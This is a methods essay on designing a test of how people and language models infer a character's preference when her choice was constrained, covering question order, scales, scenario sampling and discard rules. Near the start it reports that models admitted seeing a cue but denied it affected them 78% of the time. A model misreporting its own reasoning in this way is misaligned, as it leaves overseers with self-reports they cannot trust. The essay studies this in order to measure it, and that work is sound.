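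People can't forget the previous story, so the comparison is never perfectly equal. Shuffling the order spreads the influence of earlier stories evenly across the conditions. The researcher can also analyse only the first story each person read. With 520 people, that leaves about 40 ratings per condition, enough to show whether the main pattern depends on what came before.

The direction-flipped design is also a useful check on the finished test. For a few scenarios, the researcher adds "I think Ana likes tea" to every prompt in one run and "I think Ana likes coffee" in another. The ratings will probably move, but the constraint effect should stay about the same. The researcher needs both directions because Blandfort and colleagues found that many models with no initial leaning were easier to shift toward one side. In the task about saving people, 18% of the significant shifts were in the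 opposite direction to the cue.

Asking the model whether the remark influenced it is no substitute. In a follow-up on choices that had shifted in the opposite direction to a cue, models identified the cue but denied that it had affected them 78% of the time.

### What to ask

Readers answer the following questions after each story, in this order:

1. "Which drink does Ana prefer?" The scale runs from 0 (certainly coffee) to 100 (certainly tea).
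2. "How sure are you of that answer?" The scale runs from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).
3. "Can you tell from the story which drink Ana prefers?" The answers are "tea", "coffee" and "cannot tell".
4. "Which drink would Ana have taken at 11:00 if one thing had been different?" Readers use the first scale again for each of three changes: the machine could make coffee, the display was correct, or the manager wrote "Take what you like today".

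The order of the questions affects the answers. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. The preference rating again comes first, since question 4 lists every possible constraint. For the same reason, a model should receive the questions one at a time. *QSTN* (2025), a tool for giving questionnaires to models, distinguishes this from a battery, in which the model reads all the questions before answering any. Each story still gets a new conversation.

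A model's rating is also more informative than the probability it assigns to the word "tea". When Kang forced a small model to choose between two answers, the model put almost all of the probability on one answer for 17 of 18 question pairs. A constraint that made such a model less certain might not visibly change those probabilities.

The second question helps interpret a rating of 50. A reader who is sure of a 50 thinks Ana likes both drinks equally, while one who is unsure doesn't know whether she prefers one.

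The third question has three answers because models can favour "yes" or "no" regardless of what is asked. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 37,975 question variations and found a bias towards "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that the direction depends on the model. A yes-or-no "Can you tell?" would therefore partly measure this bias.

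Offering "cannot tell" brings a different risk, which is that models may choose it often. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy. When the answers included "Equal Preference" and "Depends", models chose one of these in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Forced choices had hidden this indecision. Leaving out the undecided comparisons made the models' rankings of values agree better with their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For one model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7.

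But when the dilemmas also allowed these answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few clear choices remained. Those models were reporting their own values rather than judging someone else's, but the same could happen here. This is another reason to make the rating compulsory and keep "cannot tell" for a separate question.

None of the first three questions separates a missing option from an unknown one. The table shows an ideal observer's answers for the baseline and the strongest version of each constraint.

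| Question | Free choice (1) | Coffee missing (4) | Coffee unknown (8) | Order (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for tea | 90 | 50 | 50 | 58 |
| How sure? | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Can you tell? | Tea | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| If the machine could make coffee | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| If the display was correct | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| If the manager left her free | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |

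When the coffee is missing, a working machine would have given Ana a real choice, and the correct display would have shown that coffee was available. When the coffee is unknown to her, the machine already works, so fixing it changes nothing and she still takes tea. Correcting the display would give her a real choice only when the coffee is unknown. A system that answers 50 to both questions for both stories has detected that something limited Ana's choice but has not identified what.

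The 60 in the last row is higher than the preference rating of 58 because Ana may have been about to take tea that day even if she usually prefers coffee.

All three changes have to appear after every story. If readers saw only the change that matched the constraint, they could tell from the question which constraint to look for, and the answer would be 50 for both the missing and the unknown coffee.

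### Why one scenario is not enough

Testing more readers on Ana's story, or running a model on it more times, would reveal nothing about other stories. Clark (1973) made this point about experiments on language, using an example from Coleman that *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells. Two researchers want to know whether people perform a task differently with nouns than with verbs. Each picks some words at random and tests a group of people on them. One finds a significantly higher result for nouns, the other for verbs. Both have allowed for differences between people but not between words.

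Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among only people or only items gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should, which is at least half the time at the usual 5% threshold.

A short formula shows why extra readers don't help. Let v be the typical variation in the true constraint effect between scenarios, s the typical variation between readers' ratings, r the number of readers per version and n the number of scenarios. If we ignore the fact that one person rates several stories, the typical error of the average effect is

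√[(v² + 2s² ÷ r) ÷ n]

For v = 12 and s = 20, using one scenario with 1,000 readers per version gives an error of 12.0 points. Using 39 scenarios with 25 readers per version takes about the same number of ratings and gives an error of 2.1 points. Adding scenarios shrinks both terms, whereas adding readers shrinks only the second. The analysis should then treat both readers and scenarios as samples, for example with crossed random effects, which *DEPART* (2026) describes as standard in psycholinguistics.

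Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis (2025), in *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, disagree with this tradition about the purpose of scenarios, which they would choose mainly to make sure that an effect arises for the reason the researcher thinks it does. In their view, five to ten scenarios are often plenty if the researcher chooses them systematically and looks at the result for each. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, had already warned that using a single scenario can leave it unclear what an experiment measures.

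An average can hide differences between pairs, as an example from Simonsohn's *Stimulus Plots* (2025) shows. A study used 20 pairs of stories to test whether revealing a person's secret wrongdoing is more acceptable if the wrongdoing was intentional. On average it was, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn and his co-authors suspect that readers wanted to get him help, which has nothing to do with punishing wrongdoing.

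A test of an AI system needs both approaches. Its results are supposed to hold for new stories, so Clark's argument applies and ten scenarios are too few. The researcher also has to show that the constraint causes the drop in ratings, and so should plot the effect for every scenario. Chance alone will produce some spread. With 40 readers per version and a true effect of 37 points in every scenario, the lowest and highest of 39 results would typically be around 27 and 47, so a scenario with an effect of 5 deserves another look.

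The researcher should also choose scenarios systematically. Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis recommend dividing the possibilities into categories, sampling within each, and keeping a written record. Here, the researcher could list many pairs of options for each of thirteen kinds of everyday choice, such as drinks, transport and sports, and draw from the lists at random. The test would then depend less on which scenarios a model writes most easily. The waits are easy to adapt to each category, since a tram may be five minutes away or a badminton court free in an hour.

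### Rules for discarding items

Some item families will fail. CORE-100, the minimal-edit benchmark, kept 100 of 141 candidates. At that rate, getting 39 scenarios takes 55 drafts. Drafting five of each of the thirteen kinds gives 65, ten more than needed.

The researcher should fix the rules before collecting any data. These could be:

| Check | Who provides the data | Discard the family if |
|---|---|---|
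| Popularity | People who read only the opening | Fewer than 40 or more than 60 in 100 would prefer the chosen option |
| Unintended beliefs | People who read the story up to the choice | The preference rating in any version differs from the baseline by more than 15 points |
| Facts | Pilot readers of the whole story | More than 20% get a factual question wrong in any version |
| Free choice | The same pilot readers | The baseline rating is below 70 |

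The limit for a single family is 15 points, rather than the 5 suggested for placebo questions, because one family rarely has enough readers for the stricter threshold. With 40 readers per version, differences of 5 points often arise by chance, but differences of more than 15 are so rare that chance would produce fewer than one across all 65 families. The 5-point threshold still applies to the average over all families, where it can reveal a fault in the template.

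The rules remove whole families, because a family without its baseline or one of its controls would leave gaps in the Latin square. Removal does not depend on whether people show the expected constraint effect. Keeping only the scenarios where they do would exaggerate the human effect, and would have thrown out the finding that adults ignore ownership. It also doesn't depend on how a model answers, because otherwise a researcher could remove the items on which a favoured system does badly.

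The baseline rule uses a preference rating, so the final human scores should come from people who did not take part in the pilot. Otherwise, families that passed by luck would make the baseline look higher than it is.

The study also needs a rule for models that give no usable number or decline to judge, as some did when Weeber and colleagues tested them. The researcher can allow two more attempts, then count the answer as missing and report the share of missing answers for each of the thirteen texts. This share matters because if a model mostly declines when the manager gives an order, its average for that text is based only on the few cases where it answered.

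### The order of work

1. Write one family by hand, as above, and publish the discard rules with a date.
2. Generate the other 64 families from the template, filling each slot once.
3. Audit the texts for surface cues and unintended differences, and rewrite those that fail.
4. Have people rate the popularity of the options, the strength of each constraint and the beliefs that each text creates before the choice.
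5. Pilot the complete stories on new readers, with the factual questions.
6. Run the models on all 65 families, which takes 65 × 52 = 3,380 prompts, and repeat some prompts unchanged to measure ordinary variation.
7. Apply the discard rules and keep three families of each kind, in the order in which they were drawn. Where fewer than three pass, draw and check replacements. Give the final 39 to new readers in the thirteen lists, and report the models' results on the discarded families separately.
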